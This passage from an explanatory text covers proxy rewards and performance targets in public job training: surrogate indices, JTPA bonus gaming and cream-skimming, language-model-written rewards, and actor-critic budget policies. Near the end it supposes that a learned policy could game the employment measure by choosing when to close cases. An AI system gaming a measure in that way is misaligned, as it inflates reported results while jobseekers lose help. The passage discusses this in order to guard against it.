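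A short window can also make a programme look too good. GAIN, a Californian programme of the 1980s, helped welfare recipients find work, and its staff in Riverside County urged them to take any job they could get. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Riverside programme raised employment by an average of 11.7 percentage points over the first 18 months, but by only 6.4 points over nine years. An agency that judged programmes after 18 months would reject some useful courses and overrate programmes like Riverside's.

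### Discounting, cost and hard limits

A window counts every month up to $T$ in full and ignores the rest, while a discount factor gives each month less weight than the one before. A month of work three years from now counts for about 70% of a month now with a monthly factor of 0.99, and about 16% with 0.95. Over a three-year window, the four-month course above is worth 1.9 months at 0.99 and 0.6 at 0.95.

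An agency may have good reasons to discount future rewards, such as the chance that a client will move away or retire. But engineers sometimes lower the discount factor because a program learns more easily when it considers a shorter future. In a job centre, this would tilt the policy towards quick placements without anyone having decided that they are better.

When the reward includes a charge for cost, a small difference in value can change the decision. If the money for the course could otherwise produce one month of work for someone else, the course's net value is 0.9 months at a discount factor of 0.99 and minus 0.4 months at 0.95. The policy would offer the course at 0.99 and refuse it at 0.95.

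The agency can work out this charge from its capacity or budget. In the earlier example, when it had one training place left, the minimum gain required of a client was such a charge. In *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks*, Behari, Zhang and colleagues (2024) apply the same idea to a restless bandit. They subtract a charge $\lambda$ for each unit of cost, which lets the program value each person separately, and look for the charge that fits the overall budget. If money is short, the charge is high and only large gains justify an intervention.

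Costs also need to be measured per extra job rather than per placement. If each of the 100 training places costs €3,000, a placement costs about €4,200 in group A and about €9,400 in group B, but an extra job costs €150,000 in group A and €25,000 in group B.

Some requirements should be hard limits rather than part of the reward. If the agency only subtracts a penalty when a client goes three months without a meeting, the policy will skip meetings whenever doing so increases the total reward. The simplest way to enforce a hard limit is to prevent the policy from choosing forbidden actions, such as withholding a benefit to which the client is entitled. The agency needs to check budget limits at every decision, because a fixed penalty on spending may keep spending within the budget on average but not in every week.

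### Predicting long-term results from early ones

If the reward counts work over three years, an agency has to wait three years to find out how well a decision turned out. A **surrogate index** can shorten the wait by predicting the long-term outcome from several short-term ones, which statisticians call surrogates.

The method of Athey and colleagues uses two sets of data. An experiment contains each person's record $X$, the intervention and the early results $S$, but not yet the long-term outcome $Y$. A set of older records contains $X$, $S$ and $Y$ for earlier clients, and it needn't show which of them got the intervention. The index is the average long-term outcome of earlier clients with the same record and early results:

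$$\mu(s,x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,Y \mid S = s,\ X = x,\ \text{older records}\,\right]$$

The researcher calculates this prediction for everyone in the experiment. If a lottery decided who got the intervention, the estimated long-term impact is the average prediction in the treated group minus the average in the control group.

In the linear case, this only takes multiplication. Suppose the long-term outcome is months of work over five years. In the older records, each extra month of work in the first year goes with 2.5 more months over five years, and a vocational certificate goes with 8 more. In the experiment, a course lowers first-year work by one month because of lock-in and raises the share of people with a certificate by 50 percentage points. The estimated impact is

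$$2.5 \times (-1) + 8 \times 0.5 = 1.5 \text{ months}$$

With first-year work as the only surrogate, the estimate would have been minus 2.5 months. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which looks at how companies judge their experiments, describes an even simpler method that multiplies the short-term effect on a measure by a conversion factor. No positive factor can work for a course with lock-in, because the early effect is negative and the later one is positive.

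The surrogate index gives the right answer if three assumptions hold:

- **Unconfoundedness.** Within the experiment, people with the same record must be equally likely to do well whether or not they got the intervention, apart from its effect. A lottery ensures this.
- **Surrogacy.** Once the researcher knows a person's record and early results, knowing whether the person got the intervention must not improve the forecast of the long-term outcome. The early results must therefore capture everything that the intervention changes for the long term.
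- **Comparability.** People with the same record and early results must have the same expected long-term outcome in the experiment as in the older records. A recession between the two could break this assumption.

The size of the error when only surrogacy fails has a formula. Let $\delta(S,X)$ be the difference in expected long-term outcome between treated and untreated people who have the same early results and record. Let $\rho(S,X)$ be the chance that a person with those results got the intervention, and $\rho(X)$ the chance given the record alone. The true impact then exceeds the estimate by

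$$\mathbb{E}\left[\delta(S,X)\,\frac{\rho(S,X)\,(1-\rho(S,X))}{\rho(X)\,(1-\rho(X))}\right]$$

If a course changes none of the early results, the fraction equals 1 and the index misses the entire effect. A course that helps people see which jobs suit them might come close to this, because the benefit could appear only when they next change jobs. Adding more kinds of early result usually helps, since each can pick up a change that the others miss.

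### The California test and what came after

GAIN is a good test because researchers assigned people to the programme at random and followed them for 36 quarters. Athey and colleagues treated the 5,445 participants in Riverside as the experiment and hid their long-term outcomes. They used data on 13,725 people from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego as the older records, ignoring who had been in the programme. They tried to predict the nine-year effect in Riverside from the first few quarters of employment, earnings and welfare payments.

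The true effect was an increase of 6.4 percentage points in average employment. The estimates, also in percentage points, were:

| Quarters of data | Early effect taken as the nine-year effect | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

Six quarters were enough to get within 0.3 points. The index was about as accurate for earnings, estimating a gain of $239 a quarter when the true gain was $249. Its standard error for employment, a measure of the uncertainty due to chance, was 35% smaller than that of the nine-year result. An estimate based on predicted outcomes can be more precise than one based on actual outcomes because it leaves out later events unrelated to the programme, such as illnesses and factory closures.

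The test was easier than it sounds because the nine-year average includes the first six quarters, so a sixth of the outcome was already in the data. With six quarters of data, Athey and colleagues found no sign that surrogacy failed, but they rejected comparability. Without assuming surrogacy, they could say only that the effect lay between minus 18.6 and plus 12.4 points. The good result therefore depended on surrogacy, which an agency with a new programme couldn't check until the long-term outcomes arrived. Athey and colleagues propose building a library of indices that have matched long-term results in several trials.

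*Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies* (2026) repeats the GAIN exercise with a harder target, employment in the ninth year alone. The estimates came closer to the true value as the data grew from 16 to 32 quarters and included earnings and welfare payments as well as employment. Assuming that the average effect over the first 32 quarters would continue gave an estimate that missed the true value by more than chance would explain. Using 32 quarters saves little time, though, because it means waiting eight years to estimate an effect in the ninth.

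The index did worse on Job Corps, a US training programme for disadvantaged young people. Hung and Chen (2026), in *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, randomly split the data from a randomised trial in two, so the two halves were comparable by design. They used results from the second and third years to predict those in the fourth. The trial showed a gain of $15.30 a week in earnings and 2.87 percentage points in the share of weeks worked. The standard index put these gains at $7.05 and 0.80 points.

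Hung and Chen suggest that lock-in and ability together caused the shortfall. More able people earn more both early and late, so low early earnings lower the index's prediction of later earnings. For someone in training, however, low early earnings can be an investment. The estimates are imprecise, so chance may explain part of the shortfall, but a direct test also found evidence that surrogacy failed.

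Their own method adjusts for unrecorded ability by using two facts from before the programme: whether someone held a high-school equivalency certificate and whether English was their first language. Its estimates were $16.43 and 3.50 points, much closer to the trial's but with larger standard errors. The method assumes that the certificate reflects ability without directly affecting early earnings, which is doubtful if employers ask for it.

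These trials suggest that an agency can use an index to decide which programmes to study for longer. They don't support using the same formula for every intervention, especially when a programme raises early employment in one place and lowers it in another.

### When a policy chooses by the index

In each of these tests, researchers estimated the effect of a programme that someone else had already chosen. A learned policy would use the index to choose programmes, so it would rely more heavily on the surrogacy assumption.

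*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) proves that if the three assumptions hold, the policy with the highest value on the index also has the highest long-term value. If they fail, the error does harm only if it turns a person's estimated gain into a loss or the reverse. This is reassuring for an agency that can help everyone who would benefit, but an agency with only 100 places also needs to rank the gains correctly. If lock-in lowered the index's estimate for group B from 12 extra jobs to one, both groups would still appear to gain, but the places would go to group A.

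Selection can also break a relationship that held in the past. In the linear example, a certificate went with 8 more months of work because earlier clients had earned it on substantial courses. Suppose a provider offers a two-day course that gives everyone a certificate. It causes no lock-in, so its index score is plus 8 months, compared with 1.5 for a substantial course. A policy that maximizes the index will send people to the two-day course even if it does nothing for them. Athey and colleagues give the similar example of clickbait advertisements, which get more clicks without making anyone more interested in the product. They recommend using several surrogates to reduce the problem.

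The index may rise while the long-term outcome falls, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates* (2023) gives the example of a streaming service that makes a change which greatly increases viewing among loyal subscribers but slightly reduces it among those close to cancelling. Total viewing could rise even as more people leave. A job centre would face the same problem if an intervention added many early weeks of work for people who were about to find jobs anyway, but removed a few weeks for people at risk of never working again.

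Even with an accurate index, when a policy picks the programme with the highest of many uncertain estimates, the real effect will on average be smaller than estimated. If ten programmes each add 2 months of work and each estimate has a standard error of 1 month, the highest estimate will average about 3.5 months. The chosen programme's estimate is highest only by chance, and the programme still adds 2 months.

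*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which deals with far larger risks, argues that a proxy needs to be validated under the selection and interventions it will guide. An employment service would therefore need to follow some randomly chosen clients, including recipients of the interventions the policy has come to favour, until their long-term outcomes are known. An index that predicted long-term outcomes for last year's courses may not predict them for the courses a policy selects this year.

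### Letting a language model write the reward

Officials usually state goals in words, such as "give priority to older jobseekers", and a programmer has to turn them into a formula. Behari and colleagues propose having a language model do this instead. Their test case is ARMMAN, an Indian charity that sends automated health messages to pregnant women and new mothers. Its staff can phone only some of the women at risk of dropping out.

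The model, Google's Gemini Pro, receives the goal in plain English, a list of the facts available about each mother, and instructions for writing the code. It proposes two reward functions. A reinforcement-learning program then trains a policy on each in simulation, and the language model receives the results broken down by age, income, education and other traits. It chooses the function that best fits the goal and uses it as an example for another round.

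For a request to favour the oldest mothers, the reward that a person had written was

$$R = 0.1\,s + 2\,s \times (\text{oldest age group})$$

where $s$ is 1 if the mother listens to a message for more than 30 seconds and 0 otherwise. The language model had to find the right group and suitable weights.

Behari and colleagues tried 16 requests in a simulation based on data from 7,668 mothers. They scored each policy against the human-written goal, with 0 for choosing mothers at random and 1 for a policy trained on the human-written reward. The language model's rewards averaged 0.93, or 0.87 without the second look at simulated results. The charity's standard reward averaged 0.57, but it was easy to beat because it treats all mothers equally rather than favouring any group.

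Vague requests led the model to produce formulas that didn't match what the writer meant. One request was to prioritise mothers who had difficulty with technology, meaning those who used a husband's or relative's phone. In one attempt, the formula also gave priority to women who couldn't read and women who preferred evening calls. In another, it gave priority only to women who both used a husband's phone and had enrolled through particular organisations. An official who asked to prioritise "people far from the labour market" could get an equally surprising formula.

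The tests covered only part of choosing a reward. Every request was about which groups should get priority, and the result counted was always whether a mother listened for 30 seconds. The tests did not cover whether listening improves health, how long to follow the mothers or what a call should cost. The feedback also showed each group's share of the total, which can rise because other groups do worse.

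Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Act*, address part of this problem by taking the final choice of reward away from the language model, because changing the reward can affect groups very differently. A separate component compares the candidate rewards using a rule the user has selected for balancing the groups' interests. In their experiments, this produced more effective and balanced rewards than a language model alone. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses reward writing with ARMMAN's data to test a way of training language models. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) warns that such rewards can inherit biases and inconsistencies from the language people use.

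Behari and colleagues tested only English requests and didn't use the system to direct real calls. They expect health experts to check the results for each group before the system is used in practice. An employment service would need the same check. Its staff would also have to supply the evidence on impact, because a language model can't work out from an official's request how many people in group B would have found jobs without training.

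## What happened when job training was managed by short-term targets

People managed job training by proxy rewards long before anyone proposed using computers to do it. The best-studied case is the US Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) of 1982, under which more than 600 local centres gave poor Americans training and help with finding work. A centre could earn extra money if its trainees were doing well when they left or soon afterwards. Some centres also took part in a randomised trial, so economists could compare the rewarded results with the training's effects. Adusumilli and colleagues later used the same trial for their simulated planner.

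### What the centres earned money for

The act was meant for people "who can benefit from, and are most in need of" its services. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002), in *The Performance of Performance Standards*, point out that these may be different people. The Department of Labor judged the centres by outcome levels, which were quicker and cheaper to measure than impacts.

For adults, the main measures were the share of trainees who had jobs on the day they officially left the programme and the average wage of those with jobs. From 1988, states could also use employment and weekly earnings 13 weeks after that exit date. Another measure was the cost per trainee in work.

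Courty and Marschke (2011), in *The JTPA Incentive System*, describe how 16 states paid bonuses based on these measures. The department initially set most targets at a level that about three quarters of centres had recently exceeded, and each state wrote its own payment rule. Georgia paid the whole bonus for meeting the targets, Illinois paid more for results up to 40% above them, and New Jersey ranked its centres against one another.

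In 1987, the average bonus was 7% of a centre's budget and the largest was 57%. Centres could spend up to 30% of a bonus on staff pay, but only 3 of 30 managers in one survey said they did. Managers also wanted the money because it let them train more people and helped their reputations, and because local politicians liked to cite it as a success.

Because the measures were averages, a centre could improve its results by enrolling only its most promising applicants and leaving part of its budget unspent. Mississippi responded by reserving some of its bonus money for centres that spent at least 85% of their budgets.

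### What a centre should do and what it is paid for

Heckman and colleagues built a model that separates the purpose of a training centre from the condition for its bonus. In the formula below, $S$ is the set of people the centre trains and $N$ is their number. $Y_{it}(1)$ is what person $i$ earns in period $t$ with the training, $Y_{it}(0)$ is what they would earn without it, $c_i$ is the cost and $r$ is the discount rate. The centre

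$$\text{should maximise } \sum_{i \in S}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\frac{Y_{it}(1)-Y_{it}(0)}{(1+r)^t}-c_i\right] \quad\text{but earns a bonus if}\quad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in S}Y_{i1}(1)\ \ge\ \tau$$

The left side is the training's total impact on the trainees over their lives, in today's money, minus its cost. The right side is their average earnings in the first period after training, compared with a threshold, $\tau$. It leaves out what they would have earned without the training and everything that happens after that first period.

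In the model, a centre can spend its bonus only on the next group of trainees, so even a manager who cares only about impact may pursue the bonus. Suppose a centre's training normally adds 1,000 months of work a year. If the centre picks people with good short-run prospects, it adds only 950 months this year but wins a bonus that pays for enough training to add 70 extra months next year. Its two-year total rises from 2,000 to 2,020 months. The country may still be worse off, because the bonus money could have paid for training elsewhere.

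When the model runs for many years, it becomes a Markov decision process with two states, one with a bonus to spend and one without. A centre that shares the public's aims distorts its choices only in the years without a bonus. Total impact across all centres can fall if many compete for the bonus and few win it. The amount of harm depends on how closely the short-run results match the impacts.

### Comparing the short-run measures with later impacts

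The trial took place at 16 centres that volunteered, because too many of the centres chosen at random had refused. A lottery assigned accepted applicants to the programme or to a control group that could not use it for 18 months. Researchers surveyed both groups after about 18 months and a random subsample again after about 30.

A trial gives impacts only for groups, so in *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?*, Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011) divided the adults of each sex into 43 overlapping groups by characteristics such as age, education, benefit receipt and training centre. They then tested whether groups with better short-run results also had larger impacts.

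The table shows the difference in earnings impact associated with a better short-run result. Standard errors are in brackets, and the impacts are totals over 18 or 30 months.

| Short-run result | Women, 18 months | Women, 30 months | Men, 18 months | Men, 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage at exit $1 higher | −$578 (304) | −$1,730 (1,281) | +$465 (395) | −$1,406 (1,653) |
| Weekly earnings after 13 weeks $10 higher | −$37 (88) | −$121 (365) | +$67 (74) | −$208 (318) |
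| Employment at exit 10 points higher | −$12 (94) | −$207 (393) | +$254 (138) | +$367 (587) |
| Employment after 13 weeks 10 points higher | +$151 (148) | −$187 (624) | +$258 (249) | +$1,872 (984) |

If the measures had predicted impact well, the figures would be clearly positive. Only the employment measures for men come close. Among women, groups that earned higher wages when they left the programme tended to gain less from it.

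Heckman and colleagues ran the same tests for impacts on the share of months spent in work. Of the 32 coefficients, 20 were negative. Seven were significant at the 10% level, four of them negative and three positive. No measure explained more than about 12% of the variation in impact between groups.

Part of this weakness is noise, because the impact on each group is an uncertain estimate that even a good measure would predict imperfectly. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the measures were unreliable than that they were negatively related to impact. Lock-in is an unlikely explanation, since the measures were often even worse at predicting impacts over 30 months, when time spent in training mattered less.

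Heckman and colleagues also reviewed six other studies of the same question, four of which reached similar conclusions. One of the four, by Burghardt and Schochet, found no systematic difference in impact between top-rated and bottom-rated Job Corps centres.

The most favourable of the six studies looked at a programme that trained welfare recipients as home health aides. People with better short-run employment and earnings did tend to gain more from the programme. All the trainees had similar backgrounds and learned the same job, so differences in their results probably reflected the training more than they would in a more varied group. A job centre that offers many services to a mixed group of clients is closer to JTPA.

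### Who got in, and whether it mattered

**Cream-skimming** means choosing whom to serve by how much they will improve the measured results rather than by how much they will benefit. JTPA gave centres an incentive to do this, but the evidence on whether they did is mixed.

Heckman and colleagues describe a study of Tennessee that estimated that if eligible people had joined at random, 61.6% of trainees would have been placed in jobs instead of 70.7%. But staff can't have caused the whole difference, because many eligible people already had steady, low-paid jobs and didn't want to join, and others had never heard of the programme. A study of four centres looked separately at each step from eligibility to enrolment. It found that among people the centres had already accepted, those who were Black, had not finished high school, came from poorer families or had not worked recently were less likely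 to enrol. Staff had the most influence at this last step, although some applicants may have dropped out by choice.

In Corpus Christi, Texas, caseworkers did the opposite of cream-skimming. They tended to accept the applicants with the lowest predicted earnings, apparently because they wanted to help the worst-off applicants, even though this hurt their centre's results. This was only one centre, but it shows that a financial incentive doesn't always determine what staff do.

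Where cream-skimming occurred, it seems to have made little difference to the programme's total impact. Heckman and colleagues first compared the treatment and control groups at each point in the earnings distribution. This comparison shows who gained, provided that training left people's earnings rank unchanged, so that someone in the middle with training would also have been in the middle without it.

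On that assumption, women in the bottom fifth gained nothing over 18 months, because they had no earnings with or without training. Between the 20th and 90th percentiles, the gain was fairly steady at around $800, and it was larger at the very top. Choosing a woman at the 70th percentile over one at the 40th would therefore have changed the total gain very little, but serving only the bottom fifth would have greatly reduced it. The pattern for men was similar but less certain.

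The second test did not need this assumption. It compared impacts between people who differed in education, work history, employment status or benefit receipt, all of which helped to predict later earnings. Only 5 of the 32 comparisons showed a significant difference, and they did not agree on whether cream-skimming helped:

- Women who received Aid to Families with Dependent Children, a benefit for poor families, gained $3,624 over 30 months, while other women lost an estimated $947. Women on the benefit usually had worse results, so avoiding them would have reduced the programme's impact.
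- Men who already had a job when they applied gained $2,839 over 18 months, while men who were not looking for work lost an estimated $2,194. Favouring men with good prospects would therefore have increased the impact.

Heckman and colleagues conclude that cream-skimming caused only modest gains or losses in efficiency, so the case against it has to rest on fairness. A centre could therefore also serve most of its harder-to-place applicants without losing much total impact. In the earlier example, the choice between groups A and B mattered a great deal because training produced six times as many extra jobs in one group as in the other, but the JTPA data show no such consistent gap.

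The estimates are imprecise, however, so large differences could have gone undetected. They also cover only people the centres had accepted. In Corpus Christi, about two thirds of applicants never reached the lottery, and impacts may have followed a different pattern among them.

### Choosing the day to count

Gaming the exit date is easier to identify than cream-skimming because it improves a centre's figures without helping anyone. *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues, 2011) brings together research on how centres responded to JTPA, including Courty and Marschke's studies of exit dates.

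A centre had 90 days after a trainee's training ended to record the exit, and success was judged by the trainee's employment status on the date the centre chose. To maximize its measured employment rate, a centre would record people with jobs immediately and keep the others on the books until they found work or the 90 days ran out. A job that lasted a week could count as a success if the centre recorded the exit that week.

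Courty and Marschke estimate that training centres raised their average employment rate at exit from 47.0% to 58.3% by choosing when to record trainees' exits. Nearly a fifth of the successes that centres reported therefore depended on the date they chose.

The end of the financial year offered a second opportunity. A centre with jobless trainees still on its books could record them before the deadline or leave them for the following year. Suppose the target is 60% and 30 such trainees remain:

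| Already recorded | Best choice for the bonus |
|---|---|
| 150 of 200 in work (75%) | Record all 30, because the rate falls only to 65% |
| 130 of 200 in work (65%) | Record 16 and leave 14 for next year, keeping the rate just above 60% |
| 110 of 200 in work (55%) | Record all 30, because this year's bonus is already lost |

Centres behaved much as this reasoning predicts. At the end of the year, centres well above or well below the target recorded jobless trainees sooner than those close to it.

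Changing exit dates inflated the centres' figures, which the government could have corrected for, but it also seems to have harmed trainees. Centres were more likely to cut training short in June, the last month of the programme year, and people who trained in June gained less in earnings. Gains were also smaller at centres that manipulated exit dates more. Courty and Marschke conclude that managing the figures took staff time away from training. The comparison between centres is weaker evidence than the June pattern, because a badly run centre might both train people poorly and manipulate its dates.

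### Payment by results in other services

Some JTPA centres passed the pressure to meet targets on to the organisations they hired. Heckman and colleagues describe Cook County, Illinois, where the centre paid training providers by results and chose them largely on their past cost per placement. It also set the providers much higher targets than the state had set for the centre, in case some providers missed theirs.

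Jobcentre Plus, the British employment service, tested team bonuses for its staff. The pilot had five targets, some easier to measure than others. According to Heckman and colleagues, the bonuses increased the number of people placed in jobs but had little effect on the quality of the service. Staff may have concentrated on what managers could count most easily.

In the Jobcentre Plus pilot, bonuses also improved productivity in small teams, but not in large ones, where each person's effort made less difference to the team's result. The analysis of the JTPA trial could not have detected this kind of benefit. If targets make everyone work harder and each trainee gains an extra $100, the programme has improved, but the relation between short-run results and impact stays the same.

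Neither case shows whether payment by results led staff to neglect the people who were hardest to place. American health care provides clearer evidence of such neglect. When the authorities published report cards on hospitals' results, providers treated fewer severely ill patients, and the study that Heckman and colleagues cite concluded that patients were worse off overall. The report cards affected hospitals' reputations rather than their payments, but they gave providers the same reason to avoid difficult cases.

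### Attempts to repair the targets

**Adjusting for the clients served.** The Department of Labor lowered a centre's targets if it served people who were harder to place or worked in a weak job market. It estimated the effect of each factor from past results and calculated

$$\text{target} = \text{national starting point} + \sum_{m}\beta_m\,(x_m - \bar{x}_m)$$

Here $x_m$ is the centre's figure for factor $m$, $\bar{x}_m$ is the national average and $\beta_m$ is the estimated effect. In an example from Courty and Marschke, 35.0% of a centre's clients receive welfare, compared with 29.8% nationally. The effect is −0.276, so this factor lowers the target for employment at exit by 1.4 percentage points. Their table starts from 62.4% and ends with a target of 56.6%, but the eight effects it lists would lower the target by only 3.8 points, to 58.6%.

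The adjustment makes it less risky for a centre to enrol welfare recipients, but the centre can still choose the most employable of them and keep the lower target. It also corrects for how well welfare recipients usually do in the programme, but not for how they would do without it.

All 16 states in the trial used adjusted targets, but centres there still manipulated exit dates. Adjustment also did little to make short-run results better at predicting impact. In one of the six studies that Heckman and colleagues reviewed, Barnow adjusted earnings and hours for trainees' characteristics and found at best a weak relation between the adjusted figures and the impacts in the JTPA trial.

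In 1988, nine of the 16 states also rewarded centres for enrolling groups such as high-school dropouts and older workers. This directly encourages centres to admit these groups, but a centre can earn the money without helping the people it enrols.

After 1992, the department replaced the measures taken at exit with ones taken 13 weeks later, hoping to reward longer-lasting jobs. In the trial data, the later measures explained less of the variation in impact than the exit measures in 10 of 16 comparisons, so measuring later was not clearly better. Heckman and colleagues also report signs that centres used quick fixes, such as transport allowances, to keep people in work until the new measurement date. Such fixes can be useful, but they may take money from help that would last longer.

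Officials phased out the measure that rewarded a low cost per job because they believed it discouraged longer training. Marschke found that centres then offered more vocational classroom courses, which were the longest and most expensive kind of training but produced the smallest gains in earnings. Measuring outcomes later seemed to have encouraged more useful training, but dropping the cost measure offset that benefit.

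The Workforce Investment Act, which replaced JTPA, moved the measurement date to six months after placement. In its early years, its targets also included the change in trainees' earnings from before the programme to after it. This change is an imperfect measure of impact because people often join just after their earnings have dropped, and their earnings would usually rise again without any training. Even so, an older study of four programmes found that before-and-after measures predicted impact much better than employment soon after the programme did, although no measure predicted it consistently. In 2002, government auditors reported that the need to meet targets might still be the main factor in deciding who got help.

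### What carries over to a learned policy

The weak relation between short-run results and impact would also affect a learned policy, because it comes from the clients and the programmes, not from the managers. If a policy were trained on JTPA's records to maximise employment at exit, its reward would favour the people who gain most no more than a centre manager's targets did. The policy might also maximise the measure more consistently than a manager. The Corpus Christi caseworkers accepted people with poor prospects even though this somewhat worsened their own results, but a learned policy would do so only if its designers put that priority into the reward or required it by a rule.

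If a learned policy can choose when to close a case, it can learn to game the measure by closing the cases of people who have jobs immediately and leaving the rest open. If it can't, staff may still choose the dates, and the policy will learn from inflated results. Measuring employment 13 weeks after exit doesn't solve this, because the exit date still determines the day of measurement. An agency could instead check everyone's employment a fixed number of months after they first register.

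JTPA managers wanted bigger budgets and better reputations, and they could respond to a bonus by working harder. A reinforcement learning policy has no such motives, so paying for results can't improve its performance by making it work harder.

The finding that cream-skimming did little harm under JTPA is also a poor reason to trust a learned policy. Caseworkers are bad at predicting who will gain from a programme, and they weighed JTPA's incentives against other priorities. A learned policy might select people much more strictly. If the programme's impact is similar for most people, strict selection would still do little harm to the total impact, but the trial was too imprecise to establish that impacts are similar.

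More importantly, the JTPA analysis was about choosing people, while a learned policy may also choose what help each person gets. Heckman and colleagues give an example of how targets can distort that choice:

| | Impact | Short-run score |
|---|---|---|
| First group, classroom training | 100 | 20 |
| First group, job-search help | 40 | 40 |
| Second group, classroom training | 30 | 10 |
| Second group, job-search help | 40 | 40 |

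To maximise impact, a centre would give the first group classroom training and the second group job-search help. With one person in each group, the total impact would be 140. To maximise the score, it would give both groups job-search help, and the total impact would fall to 80. Both groups would have the same impact and the same score in the centre's new records, so an analyst who compared the groups would not detect the loss.

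## Learning a policy from past trials and case records

The JTPA trial showed how poorly the centres' targets tracked impact, and its data can also help train a policy with a better reward. Adusumilli and colleagues built their simulated planner from the records of 9,223 people in that trial. Most agencies have no such trial and would have to learn from ordinary case records, which show what caseworkers chose and what happened next, but not what would have happened if they had chosen differently.

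### From a trial to a simulated job centre

The trial offered the programme to two thirds of the applicants, chosen by lottery. The data include each person's age, education, previous earnings and earnings over the following 30 months. Adusumilli and colleagues count all the help the centres gave, including job-search assistance, as "training", so their policy determines who gets help but not what kind.

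They first estimate how much each person gained. A regression predicts earnings with training, $\hat\mu_1(x)$, and without it, $\hat\mu_0(x)$, for someone with characteristics $x$. They then correct the difference using what the person actually earned, $Y$:

$$\hat r = \hat\mu_1(x)-\hat\mu_0(x)+\begin{cases}\dfrac{Y-\hat\mu_1(x)}{2/3} & \text{if the lottery offered training}\\[8pt]-\dfrac{Y-\hat\mu_0(x)}{1/3} & \text{if it did not}\end{cases}$$

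Suppose the regression predicts earnings of $16,000 with training and $15,000 without. A trainee who earned $17,000 has an estimated gain of $1,000 + 1.5 × $1,000 = $2,500. Someone in the control group who earned $14,400 has an estimated gain of $1,000 + 3 × $600 = $2,800.

The estimate for any one person is mostly noise, but the average over many similar people is reliable. Statisticians call these estimates **doubly robust** because they are right on average if either the earnings predictions or the treatment probabilities are right. Here the probabilities are known from the lottery, so poor predictions would make the estimates less precise but wouldn't bias them.

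The researchers then use the trial data to simulate a stream of clients. In the version with a one-year limit, 5,309 people are expected to become unemployed during the year, and the budget is enough to train a quarter of them. The simulation draws each new client at random from the trial data. Because different kinds of people lost their jobs at different times of year, the researchers sorted the applicants into four groups and estimated a seasonal pattern of arrivals for each. The simulated year ends early if the money runs out.

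The simulation is possible because the trial provides information about what a course does for a warehouse worker. A chess program doesn't need trial data because the rules of the game determine what each move does.

### The actor and the critic

Adusumilli and colleagues train the policy with an **actor-critic algorithm**, which learns two things at once. The **actor** is the policy itself. It gives the probability of offering training to a client in state $s$:

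$$\pi_\theta(\text{train}\mid s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta\cdot f(s)}}$$

Here $f(s)$ is a list of facts, such as the client's age and the remaining budget, and $\theta$ contains the points that each fact adds or subtracts. The **critic** $h(z,t)$ is a forecast of how much the agency can still achieve with budget $z$ at date $t$.

For each simulated arrival, the program goes through the same steps:

1. It draws a client and uses the actor's probability to decide at random whether to offer training.
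2. It records the estimated gain $r$, which is zero if the client gets no training, and moves to the new budget $z'$ and the date $t'$ of the next arrival.
3. It calculates how much better or worse things went than the critic forecast:

$$\delta = r + e^{-\beta(t'-t)}\,h(z',t') - h(z,t)$$

4. It adjusts the critic to reduce this error. If $\delta$ is positive, it makes the actor more likely to repeat the decision for similar clients, and if $\delta$ is negative, less likely.

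The factor $e^{-\beta(t'-t)}$ discounts the future according to the time between arrivals.

Suppose the critic estimates that the rest of the year is worth $900,000, and the client would gain $1,500 from training. After the agency pays for the place, the critic's estimate falls to $899,000. If we ignore the short time between arrivals, $\delta$ is $1,500 + $899,000 − $900,000 = $500, so the program becomes more likely to train people like this client. If the gain were only $600, $\delta$ would be −$400 and the program would become less likely to train them. The actor so learns to require a gain of about $1,000. This is much like the minimum gain in the example of the last training place, but nobody had to work backwards through every possible budget and date to find it.

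The critic has to learn faster than the actor because the actor relies on the critic's forecasts. Adusumilli and colleagues ran 20 simulations in parallel and averaged the adjustments over batches of 1,024 observations to make learning steadier. They tried three values for each of three settings. Learning was reliable over a wide range of learning rates but could be much worse or unstable outside that range. An agency using this method would need to repeat the training with different settings before trusting the result.

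### What the learned rules gained

The researchers studied two versions of the planner's problem:

| Limits on the planner | Comparison | Gain in simulated welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Budget only | Rule that shifts with the budget, compared with a fixed rule | Up to 24% |
| Budget and one year | Either learned rule, compared with a static method | About 25% |
| Budget and one year | Rule that shifts with budget and date, compared with a fixed rule | Under 1% |

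The researchers had only a budget to track, so they could obtain the 24% by solving differential equations instead of using the actor-critic algorithm. Their fixed rule trained a smaller share of clients than the shifting rule at any given budget, probably because it couldn't start generously and become stricter later. For some budgets and discount factors, the shifting rule's advantage was only moderate.

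Adding a deadline made the problem hard enough to need reinforcement learning. The static method used for comparison chooses the rule with the largest total gain if the agency applied it to everyone at once and could train a quarter of them. It ignores discounting and seasonal patterns in arrivals. Both learned rules took these into account, including the fixed one, which used only age, education and previous earnings. When the researchers turned the shifting rule's probabilities into yes-or-no decisions, its advantage over the static method rose to 28%.

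The small difference between the two learned rules may be the most useful result for an agency. An agency in this situation could publish one rule for the whole year and lose almost nothing, provided it considered the budget and the flow of clients when choosing the rule. This did not hold when the budget had no deadline, which is a good reason to compute both kinds of rule each time.

These gains are all simulated. The program scored the rules with the same estimated gains used to train them, which tends to overstate the benefit of whichever rule scores best. A rule based on age, education and earnings can beat random selection only if gains differ with those characteristics. Heckman and colleagues looked for such differences in the same trial, but few of their comparisons gave clear results.

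Adusumilli and colleagues prove that the loss from using an estimated rule instead of the best one in its class shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of people in the data. A trial four times as large would therefore roughly halve the loss. The proof does not cover errors the actor-critic algorithm makes when searching for the best rule.

### Learning what to offer next

For clients like Maria, who may need more than one intervention, the agency has to learn a dynamic treatment regime. Sakaguchi combines doubly robust estimates with backward induction to learn one from past records.

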